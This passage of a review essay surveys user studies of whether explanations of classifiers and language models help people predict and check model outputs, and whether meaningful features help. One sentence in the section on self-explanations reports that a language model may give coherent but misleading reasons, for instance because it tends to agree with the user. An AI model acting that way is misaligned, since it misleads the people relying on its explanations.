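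One remedy is to hide the class names, so that a model has to predict "Class_0" instead of "surgeon" and can no longer answer from general knowledge alone. To test this remedy, Poché and colleagues designed an explanation that revealed the hidden name, for instance by linking Class_0 with the concept "surgeon", but contained nothing about how the classifier worked. It scored 13.8 points higher than no explanation and 2.2 points higher than the best real one. When the class names were visible, it added only 0.2 points.

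An automated score can therefore be too low for a useful explanation when the class names are visible, and too high for a useless one when they are hidden. Poché and colleagues recommend including a useless explanation of this kind in any comparison that hides the class names, to check that meaningful explanations rank higher. They also recommend testing more of the classifier's errors, using several language models, and choosing tasks that the models can't easily solve on their own. The language models they used were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, so stronger ones may use explanations better.

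Other studies from late 2026 disagree about how far to trust language models as substitutes for people. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) compared language models with 50 people who read the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. In the main comparison, the best model's reliance rates differed from people's by an average of 22.5 points. Its estimates of how much reliance differed between subjects, such as law and mathematics, were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no difference would have given an error of only 4.6 points.

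Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, are more optimistic, but they test only whether language models rank explanations in the same order as people do. They repeated five earlier studies with 14 models, some much stronger than those Poché and colleagues used, and found that the models' rankings tended to agree with people's. In one study, healthcare professionals had used one of three explanation displays to improve a classifier. The rankings of 12 of the 14 models correlated positively with the human ranking, but the agreement was statistically clear for only five, and a random ranking of three displays would correlate positively half the time. Kenny and colleagues recommend using the models to complement tests with people, not to replace them.

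Another of the five studies had taught people to estimate blood alcohol levels. Language models probably know the standard formula already, so Kenny and colleagues gave them invented data with features called "x1" and "x2". As with the alien patients, this kept the models from relying on prior knowledge, but it also meant that their scores couldn't be used to test whether it helps to know that a feature is a person's weight or number of drinks.

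## Do explanations help people predict what a classifier will do?

People can better predict what a very small model will do if they can see how it works, and some explanations also help with larger models. But many of the explanations researchers have tested made no clear difference, and people who predict a model better don't necessarily make better decisions with it.

### Small models are easier to predict

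The largest of these studies used a model that predicts prices, not a classifier. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated what New York apartments had sold for, with help from a linear regression. The participants were crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay. Some had a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Some saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. The two-feature model was:

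price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Everyone saw the same apartments with the same eight facts about each, and the two models almost always gave the same rounded prediction. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, participants studied ten practice apartments and then guessed what the model would predict for new ones. People who saw the two-feature formula made the smallest errors. Seeing the weights of the eight-feature formula didn't help. People who saw them made the largest errors, although the researchers looked for this difference only after they had the data. The result fits Lipton's point that a linear formula can be too long for anyone to work through.

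In a pilot for a later experiment, people who had seen the short formula gave price estimates close to the model's predictions before they saw those predictions. They seem to have learned the formula well enough to apply it themselves.

Size is only part of what makes a model hard to follow. In their 2019 experiments, Lage and colleagues measured how long people took to answer questions correctly as rules about aliens' meals and medicines became more complicated. They recruited 900 crowdworkers and analysed the results of 367, mainly excluding those who failed the practice questions.

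| Change to the rules | Effect on time per question |
|---|---|
| One more newly defined concept | About 6 seconds longer |
| One more item in each line's recommendation | About 2 seconds longer |
| One more line | About 1 second longer |
| Conditions repeated in one more line | No clear effect |

A new concept was a name, used in later rules, for a combination of conditions. Concepts slowed people down in both the meal and the medicine versions, while the effects of length were statistically clear in only one. The number of rules, a common measure of simplicity, therefore leaves out what slowed people down the most.

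Participants were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination each time instead of giving it a name. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that readers have to find a name's definition before they can use the rule. The names were new to all participants, so the result doesn't show that a familiar term like "hypertension" would slow down a doctor, who doesn't need to look it up.

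None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy, probably because the instructions told people to put accuracy before speed. The type of question mattered more. People took about 9 to 21 seconds longer, and made more mistakes, when asked whether a change in an alien's condition would affect the result than when asked to predict a recommendation. A rejected loan applicant who wonders what to change is asking this harder kind of question.

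### Better predictions without better decisions

In the apartment experiments, participants with a model guessed its prediction, saw the real one, and then estimated the sale price themselves. On ordinary apartments, they did better than people without a model, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions, so a helpful presentation should have led them to follow the model more closely. People who could see the two-feature formula followed it no more closely than others followed the eight-feature black box, even though they reported slightly more confidence in their model. That difference in confidence did not clearly reappear in the second experiment.

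The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000, or about $1.5 million, and $700,000 of that is for the second and third bathrooms. People who saw the weights corrected this prediction less than people who had a black box, even though anyone who reads the weights can see that the extra bathrooms inflate the price.

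Rudin expects judges who can read a risk formula to adjust for what it leaves out, but the apartment result shows that people may not adjust even when they can see the formula.

Because the apartment was invented, it had no sale price, so the researchers had to assume that lower estimates were better. That assumption seems safe, because a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms had sold for $649,000 when the two-feature model predicted about $1.2 million. But the results for the real apartment were less consistent. In the first experiment, people who saw the weights stayed no closer to the model's prediction than the others did, though their estimates were further from the sale price.

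The other three experiments tested possible reasons:

- **Unfamiliar prices.** With 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, to resemble those in the rest of the United States, the results were much the same.
- **Seeing the model too early.** When 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, those who later saw the weights corrected its mistakes as well as the others did.
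- **Distraction.** In the last experiment, half of 800 people read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, seeing the weights again made people correct the model less. With it, people corrected the model more, and the weights no longer made a clear difference.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra numbers probably distracted people from the apartment. People who had just worked out the model's high prediction may also have found it hard to move away from that figure, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the effect remained when the last experiment dropped the guessing step. The researchers suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first, and hiding the weights until they want to see them.

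These results may not carry over fully to classifiers, because someone who doubts a predicted class has to accept it or overrule it and can't adjust it slightly, as they could a price. Still, Buçinca and colleagues found a similar mismatch between predicting and deciding with their simulated meal classifier.

### Which explanations help with larger classifiers?

In 2020, Hase and Bansal tested whether five kinds of post hoc explanation helped people predict the outputs of neural networks. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The table gives the change in the students' accuracy at predicting the networks' outputs, in percentage points.

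| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| A rule that nearly guarantees the output | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| The most similar stored example | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Small edits that lead to the other class | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only the result for LIME on income records was statistically clear, and the true gain there could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 points. When the same answers were grouped by type of test instead, showing people similar examples raised their accuracy by 9.5 points for predictions about altered cases. That makes two clear results in 20 comparisons, when about one would be expected by chance alone. The benefits did not add up when people received all the explanations together, although the students rated the combination among the best.

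Text may be difficult because the words change from one review to the next. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. It switched to negative when the researchers replaced several words, including "bittersweet" with "teary" and "human" with "devoid". After people saw the explanations, only 7 of 13 predictions about the altered review were right. One explanation was a rule that "bittersweet" leads to a positive rating, which didn't apply once that word was gone. LIME listed five words, all with tiny weights. Income records have the same features for every person, so what someone learns from one record is more likely to apply to the next.

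Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used images and a different test design. They assigned different people to each condition, so practice couldn't inflate the gains as it might have for Hase and Bansal, and let participants look back at the training examples while answering. They also added a group that saw maps unrelated to the classifier, in case any coloured map would make people pay more attention.

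The study tested six methods of making attribution maps, which include saliency maps. Of 1,150 crowdworkers, 723 passed the checks for the three main experiments. The classifier in the first experiment told huskies from wolves but relied on the background, like the one Ribeiro and colleagues had built. The second classifier told apart two plant families by their leaves, which few lay people can do. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and it had misclassified half of the test images.

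Participants saw five images with the classifier's outputs, predicted its outputs for seven new images without any maps, and repeated this twice with other images. These are the average accuracies over the three rounds, for some of the groups:

| Map shown with the training images | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 59% | 77% | 56% |
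| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Saliency | 66% | 85% | 60% |

Three of the six methods clearly helped with the huskies and wolves, and three with the leaves, but only SmoothGrad clearly helped with both. No method helped with the foxes. The unrelated maps didn't help with anything, so the gains must have come from what the real maps showed.

A common automatic test of a map's faithfulness removes the pixels the map marks as most important and measures how far the classifier's score falls. Faithfulness scores from this test did not predict which maps helped people. Some of the least useful maps were among the highest scoring, so a developer who chose a method by its faithfulness score alone could easily have picked one from which users learned little.

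Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps failed on foxes because they show which part of an image a classifier uses but not which property of that part matters. A viewer can see the snow when a map highlights the background behind a wolf, but when it highlights a fox's ears, the classifier might be responding to their size, shape or colour. Rudin makes a similar complaint about saliency maps. Colin and colleagues support their explanation with the finding that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. But they had only three sets of images, which also differed in many other ways, so the explanation remains a reasonable guess.

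### The result depends on the comparison

An explanation has to teach people more about a classifier than they can learn from its outputs alone. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) therefore compared explanations with a well-designed display of examples. Participants had to say which attributes the classifier relied on, rather than predict its outputs. A person would need to know those attributes to spot a bias.

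The images showed two invented animals built from blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differed in the position of their legs. In the training images, the researchers also made Stretchies more likely to be red and to have rounded blocks, and the classifier learned both patterns. The background and the animal's posture were unrelated to the class.

The simplest display was a grid of 50 images, sorted by how certain the classifier was about each. The first study recruited 50 people and kept 43 after exclusions. From the grid, 86% of them recognised that leg position mattered but only 49% that colour did, which left room for a better explanation. The second study, with 240 participants (192 after exclusions), compared the grid with two alternatives. One showed each image gradually changing until the classifier's prediction switched to the other animal. The other highlighted "concepts", recurring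 patterns that software had found inside the network.

| Attribute | Did the classifier rely on it? | Correct with the grid | Correct with changing images | Correct with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Colour | Yes | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background | No | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Posture | No | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| All five | | 81% | 85% | 32% |

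The overall difference between the grid and the changing images could easily be due to chance. The changing images helped people notice the role of colour, but they also altered the background very slightly, and some participants concluded that the background mattered.

Those participants were partly right. When the researchers changed only the background, the classifier switched its prediction to the other animal 2.6% of the time, compared with 3.9% for block shape. Sixt and colleagues treated the background as irrelevant because its effect had no consistent direction, which is a sensible rule, but nobody had told the participants about it.

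People shown concept-based explanations did worse than chance. Many expected the software to highlight a relevant attribute on its own, but it often highlighted the whole animal, which combines colour, shape and posture. The concepts also had no names and were only weakly related to the classifier's score. The result is therefore evidence against this way of discovering and showing concepts, but much weaker evidence against models that use concepts people have named in advance, such as "bone spur".

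The choice of comparison may also explain part of the difference between this study and the husky study. In the husky study, people who saw no maps had only 15 training images, spread over three rounds. If they had seen 50 at once, sorted by the classifier's certainty, more of them might have noticed the snow.

### When language models explain their own answers

Unlike the classifiers in the older experiments, a language model can write an explanation of its own answer. Several studies in 2026 tested whether such self-explanations help anyone predict what the model will answer next. In most of them, another language model made the predictions.

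Self-explanations may not be faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model can give a coherent but misleading reason, for instance because it tends to agree with the user. It adds that the same model may give different answers and explanations on different runs, and that asking for an explanation can make its answers less accurate. But an unfaithful explanation could still help people predict a model's answers.

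In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct answers out of 700, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

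Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations help people, but the two-point gain could be due to chance because the study was so small. People's confidence in their predictions rose much more than their accuracy did, which is a warning sign.

The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation was most useful when it stated a general reason that also applied to the second question. For example, one volunteer used GPT-4's mention of programmes that give free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils to predict its answer about whether pupils are guaranteed lunch. If the second question changed a condition that the explanation didn't cover, volunteers had little basis for a prediction. Some also switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that turned out not to matter.

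Explanations helped language models far more than they helped the volunteers on the same task. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker predictor and 15 for a stronger one, averaged over several kinds of question and three explained models. The weaker predictor had more room to improve, since it had scored only 40.5% on one kind of yes-or-no question without explanations. A language model's predictions matched people's about 60% of the time in the cases both had judged, compared with 50% expected by chance, so these gains are poor evidence of how much people would benefit.

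*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also used language models as predictors, so the same caution applies. It found that self-explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and that the best models' explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This suggests that the explanations contain information about the models, though human readers may not be able to use it.

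*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared self-explanations with feature attributions put into words. Three language models answered questions about short passages, and another, GPT-5-mini, then predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage. No people took part, and the answers were mostly phrases from the text, so this was not classification either. The gains are in percentage points, shown as a range from the lowest to the highest of the three models.

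| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in exactly correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence of the passage | 10 to 17 |
| That sentence and its most influential words | 8 to 9 |
| A justification written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| The attribution, reworded by a language model | About 2 |
| The most influential words alone | −1 to 1 |

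An attribution in stiff, fixed wording ("The model mainly relies on the following sentences") was much more useful than a fluent version, and more useful than a justification the model wrote afterwards. Single-word attributions were useless, which agrees with what Hase and Bansal found when they gave people LIME explanations of film reviews. It is hard to predict from a single word how a model will treat a different sentence.

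The success of step-by-step reasoning is harder to interpret. In one case, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. The reasoning mentioned the mismatch, and the predictor correctly expected the model to give no answer. But any careful reader of the passage could have noticed the mismatch without the reasoning.

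Hong and Roth used one model's reasoning to predict another's answers, to see how much of the gain was specific to the model that wrote the reasoning. Llama's reasoning raised prediction accuracy by 24 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18 points for those of the other two models. About three-quarters of the gain therefore seems to come from help with the questions, and the rest from information about Llama. Poché and colleagues found a related problem with text classifiers. Language models often predicted a classifier's output by doing the classification task themselves.

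### Would experts gain more?

Defenders of explanations can reply that most of these experiments tested the wrong people on the wrong tasks. A crowdworker who spends a few minutes on tasks about apartments or block animals has less knowledge to combine with an explanation, and less reason to study it, than a doctor who uses one classifier every day. Some of the researchers partly agree. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that results might differ for data scientists, experts in a field or people doing classification tasks, and Colin and colleagues note that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert.

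One example from the apartment study supports the defenders. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment after looking at the model's weights, which easily showed that it overpriced extra bathrooms. They say this would have been much harder with a black box. The researchers could predict exactly where the model would fail from the same weights that distracted the participants. However, they knew regression well and were looking for a fault, while the participants were trying to estimate prices.

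Explanations also helped Ribeiro's students and the child-welfare expert who objected to the missing birth dates find faults. But none of these examples shows whether they help experts more than lay people.

Experts might also gain less, because they can already predict more without help. In the leaf experiment, lay people knew almost nothing about the two plant families at the start, and the maps showed them where to look. A botanist might have known where to look without the maps. For a similar reason, the stronger language model in the study with GPT-4 gained half as much from explanations as the weaker one, though language models are poor substitutes for human experts.

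Expertise doesn't necessarily stop people from trusting a system too much, either. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of medical decision-support software in which very detailed explanations increased trust but also led people to rely on the software too heavily. People given short explanations or none didn't rely on it too heavily, but they trusted it less.

Sixt and colleagues defend artificial tasks because prior knowledge can't distort the result, as in the alien studies, and because everyone can become an expert on Peekies and Stretchies within minutes. They argue that a method that fails on these images would probably also fail on real ones with the same difficulty, such as a colour and a shape that occupy the same part of the picture. This is a convincing warning about particular methods, but it is weaker evidence of how much a radiologist, who has prior knowledge to draw on, would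 learn from an explanation of an x-ray.

None of these experiments gave experts and lay people the same classifier and the same explanations, so we don't know the size or even the direction of the difference between the two groups. But lay people are the right participants for many uses, such as testing the explanations a bank sends to rejected applicants, who need to understand them without training in statistics. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose lay participants because many people who use models or are affected by them have no special training.

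## Do people use explanations better when the features mean something to them?

If the physical-meaning criterion is right, people should use explanations better when the features represent real quantities they know. The evidence for this is mixed. People who work with classifiers often complain about features they can't understand, but in a controlled experiment, people found it harder to learn about measured quantities, such as weight in kilograms, than about simple categories.

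### Kilograms, minutes and an empty stomach

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, taught 127 people to predict the output of SafeLimit, a simulated app that classifies drinkers as over or under the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applies a standard formula with five features. Three are quantities (the drinker's weight in kilograms, the length of the drinking session in minutes, and the number of units of alcohol) and two are categories (gender, and whether the stomach was full or empty).

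Participants first made 40 practice predictions and saw the correct answer after each one. Some also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5. Others read that John was over the limit because he drank 5 units, and a control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then made 40 more predictions, this time about new people and without feedback or explanations. Each of these predictions came with an instruction to consider one feature, such as weight.

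In this final test, people were more accurate on questions about gender or a full stomach than on questions about weight or drinking time. Between practice and test, they improved on the two categorical features but not on any of the three quantities. Warren and colleagues had expected the categorical features to be easier, because psychologists have found that people rarely change a continuous quantity, such as speed or time, when they imagine how an accident might not have happened.

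The explanations themselves made less difference:

| Shown during practice | Correct predictions, practice and test | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would have changed the result | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| The cause of the result | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| The result only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The difference in accuracy was statistically clear only between the top and bottom rows. People who read about causes were the least satisfied, but they predicted at least as well as the control group. Satisfaction was again a poor measure of what people had learned.

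The advantage of categories did not clearly depend on which explanation people saw, or on whether they saw one. The experiment therefore shows more about how easily people learn a feature's role from examples than about how well they use explanations that mention it.

The study also doesn't establish that categories are easier because of what they mean. Warren and colleagues point out that accuracy fell as the number of different values rose. Drinking time had the most values, units of alcohol had fewer, and the categories had only two each. A quantity with only a few possible values might therefore be nearly as easy as a category.

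The choice of questions probably also made the categorical features easier. The researchers used only cases in which changing the feature being asked about would reverse the answer. At the same weight and alcohol intake, women reach a higher blood alcohol level than men, so in the gender questions every woman must have been over the limit and every man under it. Anyone who noticed this could answer all eight of those questions without looking at the other features. The same shortcut works for an empty or full stomach. It doesn't work for weight, because someone who weighs 80 kg can be over the limit after five drinks and under it after two.

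Some participants may also have been unfamiliar with the units. The researchers recruited from six English-speaking countries, including the United States, where people usually weigh themselves in pounds. For an American, "75 kg" has physical meaning, but it may not help them picture a person's build.

*User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), a doctoral thesis from University College Dublin, reports this experiment and two more, with 136 and 211 people. It concludes that people understand explanations about categories more easily. The larger samples make it less likely that the result is due to chance, but they don't show whether people benefit from the categories' meaning or from having fewer values to consider.

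### Should explanations replace numbers with categories?

Counterfactual explanations seldom involve categorical features unless someone designs them to. Warren, Smyth and Keane (2022), in *"Better" Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand*, searched seven datasets for pairs of similar cases that fell into different classes. In five of the datasets, pairs that differed in three features or fewer almost never differed in a categorical one. They therefore propose a method that converts numerical differences into categorical ones before showing them to users. They tested the method computationally but not with people.

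Converting a quantity into a category discards information that some readers need. Warren and colleagues suggest that a rejected applicant may find it easier to understand that their credit score must go from "bad" to "good" than from 3.4 to 4.6. The applicant still needs the numbers to know how much the score must rise. In the risk example, most patients would find "high" blood pressure easier to interpret than "150 mmHg", but a doctor who wants to bring the patient below the classifier's threshold needs to know that the threshold is 120 mmHg. An explanation can give both the number and the category, as in "150 mmHg (high)".

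### What confused child-welfare screeners

The child-welfare project *Sibyl* shows how features cause trouble in real work. Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county. These screeners usually discuss a case in teams for five to ten minutes before deciding whether to investigate it.

The researchers first gave three teams of screeners real past cases with the model's risk score but no explanation. The teams tended to ignore the score when it conflicted with their own judgement. One team said it did not know enough about what the score meant to use it properly. The score is based on the likelihood that the child will be removed from home within two years, which is related to, but not the same as, the question the screeners have to answer. Users can therefore struggle to understand what an output means even if every input is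 clear.

The researchers then built software called Sibyl to explain the scores. They tested it with 13 screeners and 12 data or social scientists who had no screening experience. Participants read descriptions of seven cases, decided whether each needed investigation, and said which displays had helped. The table gives the share of case reviews in which participants called each display helpful.

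| Display | Screeners | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature's contribution to this score | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Feature values in past cases with the same score | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Tool for changing features and seeing the new score | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Each feature's general importance to the model | 0% | 0% |

Both groups preferred the display that described the individual case. The screeners showed almost no interest in how the model worked in general. They wanted information about the child in terms they already used. The software therefore calls features "factors" and labels them "risk" or "protective". The researchers avoided the term "positive contribution" because a rise in the risk score is positive only in the mathematical sense.

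The two groups agreed about the displays but relied on the model to different degrees. Non-experts said that the score had affected their decision "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of reviews, compared with 15.6% for screeners. One non-expert could not follow a case description and deferred to the model completely. The screeners could compare the score with their own knowledge, but this didn't necessarily make them good judges of it. Their most common reason for trusting the model was that its score matched their intuition, which could be wrong.

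Some of the confusion came from features that were easy to understand on their own. The model received a child's age both as a number and as a series of yes-or-no features, such as whether the child was under one. An age group could contribute a lot to the score while the age itself contributed nothing, which looked like a contradiction. When participants changed one of these features, they couldn't tell whether the others would change with it. The researchers solved this by merging the related features and adding up their contributions.

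According to a later paper by Zytek and colleagues, the screeners often relied on age groups based on child development, such as infant, toddler and teenager. This seems to agree with the blood-alcohol experiment, but the reason is more specific. Very young children are more vulnerable, so "infant" marks a difference that matters to the decision. Equal five-year age bands would also be categories, but they would be less useful to a screener.

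The study did not measure whether Sibyl improved decisions. To protect privacy, the researchers combined real descriptions of suspected abuse with artificial feature values, so there were no real outcomes to compare the decisions with. This mixture may also have caused some of the confusion, because participants reported discrepancies between the descriptions and the software. The study is good evidence about what screeners find confusing, but no one used a version with unreadable features, so it doesn't show how much worse screeners would do with, say, standardised ages.

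### Doctors and teachers rate the features

A feature can be an established term in a field and still give an expert little information. *Comparing deep learning and concept extraction based methods for patient phenotyping* (Gehrmann, Dernoncourt and colleagues, 2018) tested ways to detect ten conditions, such as advanced heart disease and alcohol abuse, from 1,610 hospital discharge summaries. One approach used software to convert the text into standard medical concepts, which doctors had filtered for relevance to each condition. Another used a neural network that learned from the raw text which phrases mattered.

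Gehrmann and colleagues asked clinicians to rate the relevance of the five most influential concepts and the five most influential phrases for each condition, from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (a direct indicator). The network's phrases averaged 2.44 and the concepts 1.9, although many researchers would expect the concepts to be more interpretable because doctors had chosen them.

The clinicians found the concepts too general. For advanced heart disease, the list of influential concepts began with "magnesium" and also included "heart" and "chest". For alcohol abuse, "victim of abuse" ranked above "alcohol abuse". The network's phrases kept more of the context. Some phrases for depression also mentioned other illnesses, which suggested that they came from a list of diagnoses. Clinicians found these phrases more helpful than the word "depression" alone.

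The network also picked out phrases containing measurements, such as "cardiomyopathy, EF 15" for heart disease. EF is ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber expels with each beat. Clinicians had counted an ejection fraction of 30% or less as a sign of advanced disease when they labelled the summaries, so they would know that 15 was very low. A number should be more informative than a category here, because the reader knows what values to expect and where the important threshold lies. Most participants in the blood-alcohol experiment probably had no such reference points for weight or drinking time.

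But the ratings measure only whether an item seems relevant to a condition, not whether clinicians could predict either classifier's output or recognise its mistakes. The raters had also helped to label the summaries, so they knew the definitions unusually well. The researchers ranked the concepts and phrases by different methods, so part of the gap may come from the rankings. Some of the network's phrases also weren't sensible, such as "respiratory viral infection by DFA", which appeared further down its list for heart disease.

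Preferences can also go against broad, familiar concepts. Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2024), in *InterpretCC*, asked 56 teachers to rate explanations of whether four students would pass an online course. The explanations came from four models, all trained on records of what students did in the course, such as how often they clicked on videos:

- NAM adds up a separate contribution from each of the 45 features.
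- SENN finds its own concepts and illustrates them with typical examples.
- One version of InterpretCC sorts the features into groups based on research about learning, such as "effort" and "regularity", and uses only some of the groups for each student.
- The other version of InterpretCC selects a few individual features for each student, typically about 10% of them, and ignores the rest.

The teachers gave these average scores out of 5:

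| Criterion | NAM | SENN | InterpretCC, named groups | InterpretCC, a few features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful for understanding the prediction | 3.25 | 3.30 | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| Helps in judging whether to trust the model | 3.28 | 3.64 | 3.36 | 3.78 |
| Helps in giving the student feedback | 3.08 | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.77 |
| Detailed enough | 3.18 | 3.76 | 3.10 | 3.67 |
| No unnecessary detail | 3.13 | 2.82 | 3.72 | 3.68 |

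On most criteria, teachers preferred a few specific features to groups of features with familiar names. A teacher can tell a student to watch more of the videos, but it is less clear what the student should change to improve "effort". Learning scientists had preferred broad features such as "participation", but they wanted to improve courses rather than advise a particular student.

However, the models' explanations also differed in format and in how much information they gave. Swamy and colleagues had to rewrite the SENN and NAM explanations considerably so that teachers could understand them, and they acknowledge that this may have affected the ratings. They also didn't test whether the teachers could predict a model's output or would give a student better advice, and Hase and Bansal's results suggest that ratings are a poor substitute for such a test.

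### Can people recompute a feature, and does it help if they chose it?

Researchers can test people on the features themselves instead of relying on ratings. Zytek and colleagues describe a study in which Yadav and colleagues (2017) gave 35 online workers each feature's definition and formula, then asked them to calculate its value for new data. Of the 106 papers in Zytek's review, only this one ran a user study that directly measured how interpretable the features were.

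This test is objective, but it only measures whether people can follow a formula. The mixed features u and v of the rotated risk classifier might score well on it, even though their values mean little to a doctor. Conversely, most people can't measure their own blood alcohol level, but many know that a high level makes driving dangerous. A test of meaning would have to measure what people can conclude from a feature's value as well as whether they can calculate it.

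Another study in the review tested whether features are more useful when people choose them. Zhang and colleagues (2019) asked participants to select the regions of an image they considered most important for identifying the object. Participants then classified images that showed only certain regions, chosen either by people or by a model using SHAP. The regions chosen by people were not necessarily more helpful than those chosen by the model.

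So people's judgement of what is important doesn't reliably identify what other people need to see. But the participants in this study were identifying objects, not predicting a classifier's output. A region that helps a person recognise a dog could still reveal little about why a network called it a wolf. The result is a reason to test hand-picked features rather than assume they work.

### An experiment that would isolate units

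None of these studies held the classifier fixed and changed only whether its features had units. Zytek and colleagues say that standardised features are "almost never interpretable", but they base this on their work with users, not on an experiment. The risk classifier could be used to test the claim, because any difference in how well people used its original, standardised and rotated versions would have to come from the form of the features.

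The rotated form removes the names and mixes the features at the same time, so the test needs more than these three forms, ideally changing only one thing at each step.

 For the 60-year-old patient with a pressure of 150 mmHg, participants would see one of these:

| Version | What participants see | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Age: 60 years; systolic pressure: 150 mmHg | |
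| Unfamiliar units | Age: 720 months; systolic pressure: 20 kilopascals | The units become less familiar |
| Standardised | Age: 1.0; systolic pressure: 1.0 | The units disappear |
| Standardised, no names | Feature A: 1.0; feature B: 1.0 | The names disappear |
| Rotated | Feature A: 1.41; feature B: 0 | The features are mixed |

The version with unfamiliar units is useful because kilopascals measure pressure just as well as mmHg. If doctors who are used to mmHg did much worse with kilopascals, familiarity would matter more to them than physical meaning.

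Doctors and lay people would each be divided at random among the five versions. With the formula and a calculator, everyone could get every answer right, so participants should instead study a set of patients with the classifier's outputs and feature attributions, then predict its outputs for new patients without help. Four further tasks would keep the different kinds of success apart:

- **Changes.** Participants predict what the classifier would do if the patient were ten years younger. In the rotated version, both features would fall by 0.71.
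- **Faults.** They look for mistakes that the researchers have planted in the data or the formula.
- **Decisions.** They judge which real patients had the disease, and the researchers compare their accuracy with that of the classifier alone.
- **Preference.** They rate how clear and satisfying they found the explanations.

Units seem most likely to help when people are looking for faults. Suppose someone types the patient's pressure as 15 mmHg instead of 150. Her score falls from 0.9 to −3.15, a probability of about 4%, and the classifier classifies her as low risk. A doctor would immediately see that 15 mmHg is impossible. In the standardised version the pressure would be −5.75, which looks wrong only to someone who knows how rare such values are. In the rotated version she would have values of −3.36 and 4.77, and neither would show that the pressure reading was the problem.

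Names may be enough to reveal other faults. If the formula lowered the risk as blood pressure rose, a doctor could notice this in the standardised version too, because she needs to know only the feature and the direction of its effect. But if the weight for age were ten times too large, she could see in the original version that each extra year more than doubled the odds of disease. In the standardised version, she would first have to convert standard deviations back into years.

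Comparing doctors with lay people would show whether the benefit comes from medical knowledge. If it does, doctors' performance should drop more than lay people's when blood pressure is no longer given in mmHg, because doctors know more about what a pressure of 150 means. Both groups know what being 60 means, so no longer giving age in years should affect them about equally. If lay people's performance dropped as much as doctors' on the blood pressure questions, the benefit would probably come from something simpler, such as whole numbers being easier to remember than decimals.

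The experiment would need many doctors. In the blood-alcohol experiment, people's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points within each group. With the same variation, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two versions would require about 40 people per version. Detecting that doctors lose 5 points more than lay people when the units disappear would require about 80 doctors and 80 lay people per version. Even an experiment with only the original and standardised versions would therefore need about 160 doctors and 160 lay people.

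If people did equally well with both versions on every task except the ratings, units would be a matter of preference, at least for a classifier this simple. If doctors using the original version found more of the classifier's faults but predicted its outputs no better, units would be worth requiring when people have to check a classifier, but they would not make it more interpretable in Kim's sense.

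## Can interpretability be defined once and for all, and does it need to be?

Ten years after Lipton complained that researchers used "interpretability" without defining it, they still have no agreed definition. Some computer scientists have proposed a mathematical definition meant to cover the informal ones. Several philosophers doubt that a single definition is possible or necessary.

### Interpretability as an equation

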